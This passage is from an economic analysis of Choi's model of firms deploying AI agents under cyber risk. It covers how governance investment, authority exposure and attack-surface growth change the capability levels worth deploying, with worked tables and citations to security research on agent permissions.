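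This link between capability and authority is a default that companies can change, since administrators can switch auto mode off. If a hospital or other organisation uses the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, its sessions start in the stricter manual mode, although staff can still turn auto mode on. Auto mode mainly changes who approves an action rather than what the action can reach, so it matches only part of what Choi means by authority exposure.

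The same documentation suggests that a better model may not be as safe with the old permissions. A rule that blocks a command in its usual form can miss the same command written differently, and Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary. Rules that stopped an old model because of how it usually wrote its commands might not stop a new one. Anthropic recommends sandboxing, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach, however it is written. If a firm relies only on rules that match a command's wording, authority exposure could rise with capability even if nobody gives the agent new permissions.

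Security agencies also treat authority as a separate choice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to give agents the minimum privileges for each task, widen access in stages, and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice would prevent the paradox, but it has the drawback that Choi describes, because a hospital that followed it would give up automated prescribing.

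One of the agencies' invented scenarios shows how a firm can end up with the link anyway. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to avoid delays, and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments. Choi names similar causes: redesigning access limits is costly, departments resist restrictions that slow their work, and managers struggle to audit what fast-changing systems may do.

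In such a firm, the people who choose the model do not fully control its authority, so better AI can lower profit. But this is hard to reconcile with the rest of Choi's model, in which the firm sets both deployment and defence at exactly the right level. A firm with that much control over its AI could usually refuse a permission too. A firm without that control might keep using AI as widely as before when its burden rises, and bear the larger losses.

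## How governance investment changes the viable range of capability

A hospital that cannot fully control what its agent may do can still invest in governance to limit the damage from a breach. In Choi's model, this investment reduces loss severity (λ), which changes how much AI the hospital should deploy and which levels of capability are worth deploying at all.

### What a lower loss severity is worth

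At any given capability, cutting λ raises the deployment of a firm that uses AI. While the firm has no AI-specific defence, its burden is λθ, so each unit cut from λ adds θ to deployment. Choi shows that once the firm defends itself, each unit adds √(θ/λ) instead. The rate is lower because λ matters only when a breach succeeds. Each unit of λ adds θ to the damage from a successful breach per unit of deployment, and a breach succeeds with probability 1/√(λθ), so their product is √(θ/λ).

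Both rates rise with capability. The table compares the hospital at λ = 2 with the same hospital after governance investment has lowered λ to 1.25, the bank's level. Readiness (μ) is 2 throughout. The profit figures follow from the formulas and exclude the cost of the governance.

| Capability (θ) | Deployment at λ = 2 | Deployment at λ = 1.25 | Extra deployment | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
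| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.76 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 2.53 | 1.18 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 4.68 | 1.68 | 6.43 |

At capability 2, the hospital saves 0.84 on the one unit of AI it already deploys. The other 0.35 of extra profit comes from uses that were not worthwhile before. A business case that counted only the savings on existing uses would miss about 30% of the benefit. Choi likewise describes governance as an enabling investment rather than a compliance cost.

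The hospital's profit more than triples before subtracting the cost of the programme, but its security statistics get worse. Its breach probability rises from 0.50 to 0.63 because less defence is worthwhile when a breach does less damage. Its remaining expected loss rises from 2.00 to 2.91 because it now uses AI almost twice as widely.

Choi suggests that a firm with a large security discount may gain more from lowering λ than from buying better AI. Under the formulas, for a firm that defends its AI, a 1% cut in λ adds more deployment than a 1% gain in capability θ whenever θ is below 4λ. That threshold is 8 for the hospital and 5 for the bank. The comparison ignores what each improvement costs.

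However, a small cut in λ does not always add more profit at higher capability. The added profit depends on how much AI the firm deploys, and on the falling part of the deployment path, the firm deploys less as its AI improves. With μ = 2, the profit from a small cut rises steadily with capability only if λ is at most 2.25. At some capability levels, a firm with λ above 3 deploys no AI, so a small cut adds no profit.

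### Where deployment stops and starts again

A firm that defends its AI deploys some of it only if the value of the first unit exceeds the burden:

θ + μ + 1 > 2√(λθ)

Writing x for √θ turns this into a quadratic:

x² − 2√λ × x + (μ + 1) > 0

The left side is zero at x = √λ ± √(λ − μ − 1). If λ is below μ + 1, the second square root has no real value, so the left side never reaches zero and the firm deploys some AI at every capability. If λ is above μ + 1, the firm deploys nothing between

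θ = (√λ − √(λ − μ − 1))² and θ = (√λ + √(λ − μ − 1))²

The viable range consists of everything outside that gap. The next table gives the gap for μ = 2.

| Loss severity (λ) | Capability levels with no deployment |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 to 13.3 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 |
| 3.5 | 1.35 to 6.65 |
| 3.1 | 2.09 to 4.31 |
| 3 | only 3 |
| below 3 | none |

A λ of 4 would describe a hospital whose breaches cost twice the healthcare average, perhaps because all its systems share one open network. At capability 0.5 it deploys 0.67. At capability 4 each unit of AI is worth 6 but carries a burden of 7, so it deploys nothing. At capability 10 it deploys again, though only 0.35.

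As governance lowers λ, each equal cut closes more of the gap than the one before. Cutting λ from 4 to 3.5 shortens the gap by 2.7 units of capability, and cutting it from 3.5 to 3 closes the remaining 5.3.

Under the formulas, keeping λ below μ + 1 guarantees some deployment at every capability, but exceeding that threshold rules out only the middle of the range. Choi writes, however, that the firm then shuts down AI deployment altogether, and that "no deployment is worthwhile at any capability level". If that were so, the hospital with λ = 4 could deploy AI profitably only by improving its governance or readiness. According to the formulas, it could also keep a simple system or wait for a much more capable one.

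None of Choi's four industries has a gap, because the highest λ is 2 and the limit is 3. The gap could still affect individual firms, since λ depends on a firm's own controls as well as its industry.

The conclusion that simple AI is worth deploying under weak governance is less robust than the conclusion for more capable AI, because it requires readiness to add value that does not depend on capability. If readiness multiplied capability instead, so that each unit of AI were worth three times θ, the hospital with λ = 4 would deploy nothing below capability 1 and some AI at every level above it. Cutting λ to 3.5 would lower that minimum to about 0.74, and cutting it below 3 would remove the minimum. Governance widens the viable range in both versions, but the advice to keep a simple system holds only when readiness adds value independently of capability. Neither version has an upper limit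 on viable capability, although one can appear if authority exposure grows much faster than capability.

The formula for the lower edge of the gap also requires enough readiness, and a μ of at least 1 is always enough. If μ is below 1 and λ is above 1/(1 − μ), the firm stops deploying at θ = μ/(λ − 1), before defence becomes worthwhile.

### Better governance and the choice to upgrade

Governance also changes which upgrades are worth making. When the hospital's λ is 2, a new system needs a capability of 4.5 to justify replacing the old one, which has a capability of 0.5. Cutting λ to 1.25 lowers that threshold to about 2.17.

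Suppose the hospital bought better governance and a new model as a single project that cut λ to 1.25 and raised capability to 2. Profit before the cost of the project would rise from 1.13 to 1.69. With the new governance and the old model, it would rise to 1.76, so all of the gain would come from the governance, and the new model would reduce profit by 0.07. For the upgrade to capability 2 to pay, the hospital would have to lower λ to about 1.2.

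### The price of governance

So far governance has cost nothing. In an appendix, Choi lets a firm that starts with a given λ cut it by an amount I at a cost of

kI²/2

Here k measures how hard the organisation is to change. Each further cut costs more than the one before, since the next small cut costs k × I per unit. The firm keeps cutting until that cost equals the extra profit. For a firm that defends its AI this happens when

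kI = α√(θ/λ)

and for one that does not, when kI = αθ. Deployment, α, appears in both conditions because every unit of AI benefits from the same segmentation.

The table shows this calculation for a hospital with θ = 1, μ = 2 and a starting λ of 2. Choi gives no numerical examples of this kind.

| Difficulty of change (k) | Best λ | Deployment | Profit before governance cost | Governance cost | Net profit |
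|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no governance investment | 2.00 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

With k = 4, the hospital should make only a small improvement. If it cut λ all the way to 1, the work would cost 2.00 and bring in a profit of 2.00. The hospital would be left with nothing, which is less than it would have had without the work.

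Choi uses the term "rational security debt" for the weakness that such a firm leaves in place. However large the benefits of good governance, a high enough k keeps the firm in the range where better AI makes it deploy less. In this example, any k above 2 is high enough. Poor controls therefore do not prove that a firm is carelessly managed, although the model does not establish how many real firms have poor controls for this reason.

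The last row should not be taken literally, because a λ of zero would mean that a breach of the AI does no damage, which no amount of segmentation can achieve. The cost formula produces this result because it lets a firm remove the last of the damage for a finite sum, much as Willemson's counterexample to the 37% rule lets a firm remove a threat completely. Choi's text describes containment as becoming disproportionately expensive, and if the cost rose more steeply as λ approached zero, the firm would stop reducing λ earlier.

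Some of the difficulty of change is specific to AI agents. The developer of a phone app can decide in advance which files the app needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent often has no such developer, only a user who describes a task in ordinary language and may know little about security. Somebody has to write the access policy, or software has to infer it from the request. Choi notes that AI might also help enforce access rules, which would lower k, but leaves this out of the model.

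A proposed American regulation gives a rough idea of the sums involved. In *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed stricter security rules for organisations that hold health data. *Your IT Security Budget May Need to Increase*, by the law firm Manatt, lists requirements that include network segmentation, multi-factor authentication, penetration testing and compliance audits. Officials estimated that the rules would cost all affected organisations combined about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each later year, according to BenefitsPRO (2025).

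These figures cover the whole package, so they do not give a value for k. They suggest that stronger security needs constant upkeep, whereas Choi's formula counts the cost of cutting λ only once. Choi treats profit as a present value over the firm's planning period, so the upkeep could be added to the initial cost, which would raise k. The health sector will not face these costs soon. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), written by a trade group for makers of health-record software, reports that HHS took the final rule off its current agenda and delayed it until at least July 2027.

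### Why the best investment can jump

In Choi's model, governance has increasing returns over much of its range, unlike protection in the Gordon-Loeb model, where each further dollar achieves less than the one before. A hospital that has already lowered λ deploys more AI, so the next cut protects more uses. It also spends less on defence per unit of deployment, so a larger share of the damage remains for the next cut to reduce.

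The next table shows this for a hospital with θ = 1, μ = 2 and a starting λ of 2.5. The last column uses k = 1.28. Both columns give rates per unit of λ.

| λ reached so far | Extra profit from the next small cut | Cost of the next small cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.56 |

The first cuts to λ are profitable. Around λ = 1.5, a further cut costs slightly more than it earns, but by λ = 1.0 cuts are profitable again. The hospital therefore has to compare total profits at two possible stopping points, one on each side of the unprofitable stretch. The better one is λ = 1.60 when k, the difficulty of change, is 1.29, but λ = 0.71 when k is 1.28. This fall of less than 1% in k almost quadruples governance spending, from 0.52 to 2.04, and raises deployment from 1.47 to 2.29.

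At the jump, the two plans earn almost the same, about 0.56, so a hospital with imperfect estimates of its costs could reasonably choose either. Two similar hospitals could therefore end up with very different controls without either making a costly mistake. Choi gives the condition for a single best investment and does not discuss jumps.

Stopping too early is much more expensive for a firm inside the gap. The hospital with λ = 4, a capability of 4 and k = 1, for example, currently deploys no AI. Cutting λ to 3 would cost 0.50 and earn almost nothing, because deployment would rise only to 0.07. Cutting λ to 1 would cost 4.50 and earn 4.50, and cutting it to 0.5 would cost 6.13 and earn 8.70. A hospital that tried a modest programme first and judged governance by the result would give up long before the investment earned more than it cost.

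Rising capability can cause the same kind of jump. With a starting λ of 2 and k = 4, the hospital should lower λ to 1.74 if its AI has a capability of 1 and to 1.60 if the capability is 2. At a capability of 4, the hospital should remove as much of the damage as it can. Since segmentation takes years to build, a hospital that expects better AI should plan its controls for the later system. Choi's model does not cover how early to begin, because it has only a single period.

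### Controls that slow the work

Choi assumes that a cut in λ leaves the value of AI unchanged. If access limits slow work down, governance has a second cost, which grows with the number of uses. Zhao and Johnson (2010) modelled this conflict in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, where a firm has to protect information against misuse but still give employees the access they need to create value. The Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash* traces their work to Johnson's month-long study of a large investment bank.

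The cost is easy to add to Choi's equation. Suppose that new access limits lower the value of each unit of AI by f. Deployment becomes

α = θ + μ − f − burden

Profit is half the square of deployment, so even before the firm pays for the limits, they raise profit only if they reduce the burden by more than f. At capability 2, cutting the hospital's λ from 2 to 1.25 saves 0.84 per unit of deployment, and each unit is worth 4. Before their cost, the limits therefore raise profit if they destroy less than about 21% of the AI's value.

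This condition can reverse the result that governance is worth more as capability rises. If the limits destroy a fixed share of the AI's value, the loss grows in proportion to θ + μ, while the saving for a firm that defends its AI grows only with the square root of θ. With a 10% loss of value, the same cut in λ is worthwhile for capabilities between about 0.3 and 31. With a 20% loss, the range narrows to between about 1.1 and 3.7. Very capable AI may justify less restriction if the restrictions are blunt enough to remove a fifth of its value.

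The limits destroy less value when they fit the task more precisely. *SkillScope* (2026) tested this on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a particular job. Many skills do more than the user asked for, such as sending a report to an outside service when the user only wanted it saved. Removing those actions outright left 144 of 249 legitimate tasks working. Allowing each action only for tasks that needed it kept all 249 working and stopped 89% of the excessive actions.

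If the hospital lost 42% of its AI's value, as the outright removals would suggest, it would have to cut λ from 2 to below about 0.67 to break even. If it used limits that caused no tasks to fail, any cut in λ would help. This calculation assumes the failed tasks were worth as much as the others, which the experiment did not measure.

Narrow permissions can still block access that an agent needs for its work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared permissions based on an employee's role with permissions that a small language model chose for each task. The tests used written tasks from an invented company and gave more weight to riskier permissions. Role-based limits removed 28% of the exposure created by granting every permission. Adding task-level selection raised the reduction to 84%, but 21% of tasks lost at least one permission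 they needed, above the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for a usable system. A looser setting reduced that share to 16% but nearly doubled the unnecessary authority that remained.

The hospital would still gain from the trade in Choi's model. An 84% cut in authority exposure has the same effect on damage as an 84% cut in λ. If every obstructed task became worthless, the value of each unit would fall from 4 to 3.16 and the burden from 3 to 0.62, so deployment would rise from 1.00 to 2.54. But this calculation assumes that breach damage falls in proportion to the permissions removed. If an intruder could do most of the harm with the remaining permissions, the saving would be much smaller.

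*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should judge access limits by the wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users they cause, as well as by the attacks they prevent. Users who find a limit too slow may also undo it by granting broad permissions in advance.

One way to reduce the friction is to make extra access temporary. Zhao and Johnson proposed letting employees exceed their normal access when they saw a need, with audits and incentives to discourage misuse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents, which would normally hold very little authority and borrow more for a limited time by drawing on a budget that refills. The software that plans an agent's actions would take into account how much of the budget each option uses and could choose one that needs less authority. The paper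 presents a model and a worked example, so it is still unknown how much work such a scheme would obstruct in practice.

Human approval is another control that costs time, and Darapaneni and colleagues give a simple formula for how much of it is worthwhile. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread from one unreviewed action to another. The cost per action is

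c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a conceptual model, not estimated from data, in which the share of actions to leave unreviewed that minimizes cost is (c − h)/(2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1. In their examples, staff should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the harm (h) is about a third of the review cost (c), and 8% when it is 80% of the review cost. When the harm exceeds the review cost, they should review everything.

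The formula also implies that some governance can save time. If the pharmacy system automatically rejected large dose changes, a mistaken prescription would do less harm, and doctors could approve far fewer prescriptions by hand. In the two examples, lowering the harm from 80% of the review cost to a third would cut the share of actions needing review from 92% to 22%. Limiting dose changes could therefore both lower λ and speed up the work.

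## Which results survive other growth rates

Choi's main model assumes that a 1% rise in capability raises both the AI's productivity and its authority exposure by 1%. There is little evidence for either rate, so it matters which results depend on them. More generally, productivity could grow as θ^η and authority exposure as θ^γ, where θ is capability and the main model sets both exponents to 1. If γ = 2, a system twice as capable has four times the authority exposure. If γ = 0.5, it has 41% more, and if γ = 0, it has no more.

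### Productivity against the square root of exposure

The best deployment is now

α = θ^η + μ − burden

The burden is λθ^γ while the firm has no AI-specific defence, and 2√(λθ^γ) − 1 once it defends itself. The square root halves the exponent, so a defended firm's burden grows roughly as θ^(γ/2). At high capability, the outcome therefore depends on how η compares with γ/2:

- If η is larger, productivity eventually outgrows the burden and deployment rises.
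- If η is smaller, the burden wins and the firm eventually stops using AI.
- If they are equal, deployment rises when λ is below 1/4 and falls when it is above.

Choi varies γ and η in separate appendices, but the formulas imply that only the ratio γ/η matters. Capability has no natural unit, so we can measure it by θ^η instead of θ, and exposure then grows as this measure to the power γ/η. For example, a model with η = 0.5 and γ = 1 is the same as one with η = 1 and γ = 2, except for the scale used to measure capability.

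This makes the model easier to test, because researchers would not need to agree on a scale for AI capability. They could compare how much value and how much authority rose over the same set of upgrades. From here on η is 1, so γ stands for the ratio.

### From steady growth to shutdown

Choi's retailer (λ = 0.71, μ = 2) never faces the deployment paradox in the main model. The table shows how its deployment changes with γ. Choi reports the figures for γ = 1 up to capability 4, and the rest follow from the formulas.

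| Authority elasticity (γ) | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 | θ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 | 2.29 | 3.29 | 5.29 | 9.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 3.00 | 4.62 | 8.17 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 3.63 | 6.23 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.23 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 2.29 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.29 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

Every row gives 2.29 at capability 1, because 1 to any power is 1. A lower γ therefore means more exposure for systems below capability 1 and less for systems above it.

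When **γ = 0**, exposure does not depend on capability, so each extra unit of capability adds one unit of deployment. There is no paradox, even if the firm's controls are weak. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company security, describes agents that receive all the permissions of the employee they work for, which are often more than the employee needs. Such an agent has wide access however capable it is. Suppose the hospital gave every agent enough access to create a burden of 3, its burden at capability 2 in the main model. It would deploy nothing below capability 1, but 1.00 at capability 2 and 3.00 at capability 4, where the main model gives 1.34.

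**When γ is between 0 and 1**, exposure rises steeply at first and then levels off. Deployment therefore falls as capability first rises from zero, for any positive λ, even one below 1. With γ = 0.5, the fall is slight for the retailer, whose deployment drops from 2.00 to 1.87 as capability rises from zero to 0.13, then grows without limit. The hospital (λ = 2) has a larger fall, but its deployment starts to rise again at capability 0.63 instead of 2. It would then replace its old system, which has capability 0.5, with any system above about 0.78, instead of waiting for one at 4.5.

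**γ between 1 and 2.** Deployment can rise, fall and rise again. The burden grows fastest at the point where defence becomes worthwhile, where another unit of capability adds γλ^(1/γ) to it. If that is at most 1, deployment never falls. The condition is the same as

λ ≤ γ^(−γ)

which gives a limit of 1 at γ = 1, 0.54 at γ = 1.5 and 0.25 at γ = 2. Choi's result that cutting λ to 1 removes the paradox is therefore specific to γ = 1. With γ = 1.5, the retailer deploys less AI as capability rises from 0.88 to 2.55, though the total fall is only 6%.

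The hospital does much worse. With γ = 1.5, it deploys no AI between capabilities of about 2.3 and 51, whereas in the main model it always deploys some. Choi's condition for deployment at every capability, λ below μ + 1, does not guarantee deployment here. The model still predicts an eventual recovery, but one too distant to be of much use to the hospital.

### Capability ceilings

When γ is above 2, there is a level of capability beyond which the firm deploys nothing, however good the AI becomes. At γ = 2 there is a ceiling only if λ is above 0.25, and it lies at

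θ = (μ + 1)/(2√λ − 1)

For higher values of γ, one has to solve for the ceiling numerically. Choi gives conditions under which deployment falls but does not calculate these ceilings. The table lists them for μ = 2.

| Loss severity (λ) | Ceiling at γ = 2 | Ceiling at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 7.24 | 2.46 |
| 0.25 | none | 3.47 |
| 0.01 | none | 30.2 |

At γ = 2, governance can remove the ceiling by cutting λ from 1 to 0.25. At γ = 3, the same cut only raises the ceiling from 1.79 to 3.47, and even a 99% cut leaves a ceiling of about 30. Greater readiness also raises the ceiling. With γ = 2 and λ = 1, increasing μ from 2 to 5 moves it from 3 to 6.

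A ceiling also changes the choice between an old system and a new one. In the main model, a firm should keep its old system until a good enough replacement arrives. If γ is 3 and λ is 1, profit peaks at a capability of 0.58, and a firm at that level should never upgrade. Cutting λ to 0.25 doubles the most profitable capability to 1.15. Governance then determines how capable an AI the firm should buy, as well as how widely to use it.

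### Is exposure likely to grow that fast?

One reason to expect a high γ is that an agent's tools work in combination. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an agent's attack surface grows with the product of its added parts, such as tools, memory and credentials, rather than their sum. A file reader and an email program may each be harmless, but an agent that has both can send files to an outsider. Five tools form 10 pairs, and ten tools form 45. If doubling capability doubled the number of tools from five to ten, and every pair were equally dangerous, γ would be slightly above 2. It would probably be lower in practice, because many pairs would add no danger and the hospital has a limited number of records to steal.

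Data on breach costs suggest a lower figure. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) cites an estimate by Jacobs that the cost of moderate breaches rises with the number of records to the power of 0.76. Romanosky, using data that included larger breaches, found a power of 0.3. Doubling the number of stolen records would raise the cost by 69% under Jacobs's estimate and 23% under Romanosky's. If the number of records an AI could reach grew in proportion to its capability, γ would be 0.76 or 0.3. For γ to exceed 2, that number would have to grow faster than capability to the power of 2.6 under Jacobs's estimate, or 6.7 under Romanosky's.

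But these estimates are based on record counts from breaches that predate AI agents. The harm from an altered prescription or a fraudulent payment does not depend on how many records the agent can read. The estimates are therefore better evidence about assistants that only read data than about agents that act.

The ratio also depends on how quickly AI becomes more valuable as its capability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 AI models or with none. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, and each year of model progress cut task time by 8%.

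As a rough calculation, a further 8% cut in time would raise the 81% gain to about 97%, making the gain about 19% larger. For γ/η to exceed 2, authority exposure would have to grow by more than the square of that growth factor, or about 43% a year. A company that expanded its agents' access that quickly while their value grew at this rate would be heading for a ceiling. The calculation attributes the whole gain to capability. If part of it came from readiness, the rest would be growing faster, and exposure could also grow faster before γ/η exceeded 2.

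The gains were much smaller on the tasks where authority matters most. AI added $1.58 a minute to total earnings on analytical tasks. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, it added only $0.34, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants used a chat window with limited access to tools, so the experiment probably understates what agents can do.

Merali also found that models working alone produced better output as their training compute grew, while the quality of people's work with AI help hardly changed across model generations. This suggests that η is higher when AI works alone. An agent that works alone also tends to need more authority, so switching to autonomous work could raise both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

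### How well defence works

The limit of γ = 2 comes from Choi's formula for the probability of a breach, α/(α + d). Other formulas give a different limit or none.

With γ = 1, another unit of capability adds λ times the breach probability to the burden, whatever the formula, because a small change in defence spending saves as much as it costs when spending is already at its best level. The firm deploys less whenever this added burden is above 1. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a firm with λ of 1 or less never cuts back. If an undefended firm's breach probability is 1, as in Choi's model, a firm with λ above 1 cuts back until defence has lowered the probability to 1/λ, which is 50% for the hospital. This supports Choi's claim that the paradox is not an artefact of the square root.

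The formula does determine how soon the hospital reaches 50%. Defence is more effective if the breach probability is [α/(α + d)]², the simpler Gordon-Loeb family with b = 2. The hospital's turning point then moves from capability 2 to 0.71, and an upgrade from 0.5 to 2 raises its deployment from 1.61 to 2.00 instead of lowering it. For any b, a defended firm's burden grows roughly as θ^(γ/(b + 1)), so with b = 2 a ceiling appears only when γ reaches 3.

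In Gordon and Loeb's other family, each unit of defence cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage, so the burden grows only with the logarithm of exposure and no value of γ creates a ceiling. No value of γ creates one under the function in Willemson's counterexample either, because that function lets a firm remove a threat completely for a fixed sum. If the hospital could do that for each unit of deployment, its burden could never exceed the price of full protection.

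Defence could also be less effective than Choi assumes. In all these formulas, a firm can push the breach probability as close to zero as it likes. If no amount of spending could bring the hospital's breach probability below 0.6, then once the probability reached that floor, each further unit of capability would add 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the burden and only 1 to the value. Deployment would then keep falling and reach zero at a capability of about 6.7, even with γ = 1. With any floor above zero, the burden eventually grows as fast as exposure does, so a ceiling appears whenever γ is above η, not just when γ is above 2η.

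A floor is plausible for AI agents today. Darapaneni and colleagues class prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads, as an open problem, and contrast it with older attacks on software, for which defences are mature. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested controls that lowered the rate of successful attacks by 10 percentage points but gave no protection against hidden instructions. Better controls may exist, so this does not establish where a floor lies. But the assumption that defence can always be improved further looks like the weakest of those behind the eventual recovery in deployment.

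### Attack surfaces that grow faster than deployment

Choi also considers a breach probability of

α^β/(α^β + d)

With β above 1, the attack surface grows faster than deployment, so a firm that doubles its deployment has to more than double its defence to keep the probability constant. Choi expects this because an attacker can probe many entry points and needs only one, while the firm has to defend them all. Jamshidi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 24% of the time against one agent and 86% against seven, when any single agent could trigger an action. If defence is held constant, the success rates for one, three, five and seven agents imply a β of about 1.3 to 1.5. A rule that required several agents to agree would give a lower β.

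Choi calls the choice of β = 1 "intentionally conservative", meaning that a higher β would strengthen the paradox. For a firm that defends itself, deployment falls with capability when

[(β + 1)/2] × α^((β − 1)/2) × √(λ/θ) > 1

At β = 1 this reduces to θ < λ. At β = 2 it becomes 1.5√α × √(λ/θ) > 1, which is easier to satisfy than the original condition only if 1.5√α > 1. Choi's claim therefore holds only when deployment, α, exceeds 4/9. The threshold is 0.41 at β = 1.5 and 0.5 at β = 3.

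Choi's four industries pass this test. With β = 2, upgrading from capability 0.5 to 2 cuts the hospital's deployment from 1.50 to 0.58 rather than 1.00, and its turning point moves from capability 2 to 2.57. Even the retailer cuts deployment by 1% between capabilities 4.8 and 5.3, because the lowest λ that produces a paradox falls from 1 to 2/3.

The claim fails for firms close to giving up on AI. With μ = 2 and λ = 2.8, deployment in the main model falls to 0.20 and starts to recover at capability 2.8. With β = 2, it falls only to 0.38 and starts to recover at about 2.4. When deployment α is below 1, α² is smaller than α, so a high β gives a small deployment less attack surface than the main model does.

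For the same reason, a β above 1 removes the gap in the viable range. The hospital with λ = 4 and capability 4 deploys nothing in the main model but 0.27 with β = 2. If γ is 3, deployment approaches zero as capability rises but never reaches it, so there is no ceiling either. Choi's assumption is therefore conservative about how sharply many firms cut back, but not about whether they should use any AI.

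These results depend on the assumption that attackers will hardly notice a very small deployment. That is doubtful for an agent with access to the whole patient database, since one such agent may be enough for a serious breach.

### Readiness that adds exposure

If a fraction ω of readiness counts as authority exposure, the turning point falls from λ to λ − ωμ. Choi concludes that such spillovers narrow the range in which the paradox occurs but do not overturn it if they are small enough.

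A narrower range does not mean the firm is better off. The formulas give a minimum deployment of μ(1 − ω) + 1 − λ, compared with μ + 1 − λ in the main model. If half the hospital's readiness adds exposure, its turning point moves from capability 2 to 1, but its deployment at the turning point falls from 1.17 to zero. At capability 4 it deploys 0.68 instead of 1.34. If all its readiness adds exposure, the paradox disappears, but only because the hospital deploys nothing until capability passes 3.8.

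Spillovers also make readiness a weaker remedy. In the main model, each unit of μ adds one unit of deployment. For the hospital at capability 4, raising μ from 2 to 3 adds only 0.69 units of deployment if half of readiness creates exposure, and 0.44 if all of it does. A hospital that redesigns its work around an agent would therefore benefit from also limiting the new connections.

### AI that improves governance

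So far better AI has made breaches more harmful and has done nothing to contain them. Suppose instead that it also helps to enforce access limits, so that λ falls as capability rises:

λ = λ₀θ^(−φ)

Here λ₀ is loss severity at capability 1, and φ is the percentage fall in loss severity for each 1% rise in capability. Damage per unit of deployment becomes λ₀θ^(γ − φ), so AI-assisted governance has the same effect as reducing γ by φ.

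If φ is 0.5, each doubling of capability cuts λ by 29%. With γ = 1, this moves the hospital's turning point from capability 2 to 0.63. If φ is at least as large as γ, the paradox disappears. Ceilings are harder to remove. With γ = 3 and λ₀ = 1, halving λ with each doubling of capability (φ = 1) raises the ceiling only from 1.79 to 3, but any higher φ removes it. A single cut in λ, however large, cannot remove the ceiling, so if exposure grows very quickly, controls have to keep improving along with the AI.

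AI could help with access rules, because people often state them in ordinary language and someone then has to turn them into code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested this on 372 written rules. A language model with a single prompt produced correct code for 15.3% of them. When they split the job into steps and added automatic checks and repairs, the figure rose to 50.3%. They counted code as correct only if it compiled, met style checks and passed tests of both permitted and forbidden requests.

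The mistakes tended to be dangerous. For example, a rule about "the assigned nurse" could become a rule that admitted every nurse. The single prompt got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong. A hospital that used such code unchecked could raise its λ. The experiment gives no estimate of φ, because both methods used the same underlying model and the improvement came from better procedure. Estimating φ would require repeating the test with models of different capability and measuring how much less damage the resulting rules allowed.

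AI can also make defence more effective, which lowers the probability of a breach without changing λ. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities declined after software defenders gained access to an AI model called Mythos. The decline was concentrated in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already exploiting when the flaws become public. This is consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers do.

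If each unit of defence spending in Choi's model buys θ^δ units of protection, the burden at high capability grows as θ^((γ − δ)/2), so δ works much like φ. But the decline in zero-days benefits every firm that uses the software, including firms with no AI. The decline is therefore evidence that AI in general can help defenders, but it doesn't show that a firm's own upgrade improves that firm's protection.

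### Results that hold, bend or fail

The table groups the main results by how well they hold under these changes. "Baseline" means γ = η = 1, β = 1, no exposure from readiness, no help from AI in governance or defence, and Choi's original breach formula.

| Result | Where it holds | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk makes a firm deploy less AI than it otherwise would | Every variant | Only the size of the shortfall varies |
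| Lower loss severity never reduces deployment | Every variant | Only the size of the gain varies |
| Better AI never reduces deployment if exposure does not rise with capability | Every variant | Nothing tested here |
| Better AI can reduce deployment | Some | Fails if φ is at least γ, or if enough of readiness adds exposure |
| A large enough cut in λ removes the paradox | Some | Needs γ/η from 1 to 2; a fall at low capability remains below that range, and a ceiling above it |
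| Deployment eventually recovers at high capability | Some | Needs γ below 2η, or below η if breach probability has a floor |
| Under weak governance, some levels of capability are not worth deploying at all | Some | Fails if β is above 1 |
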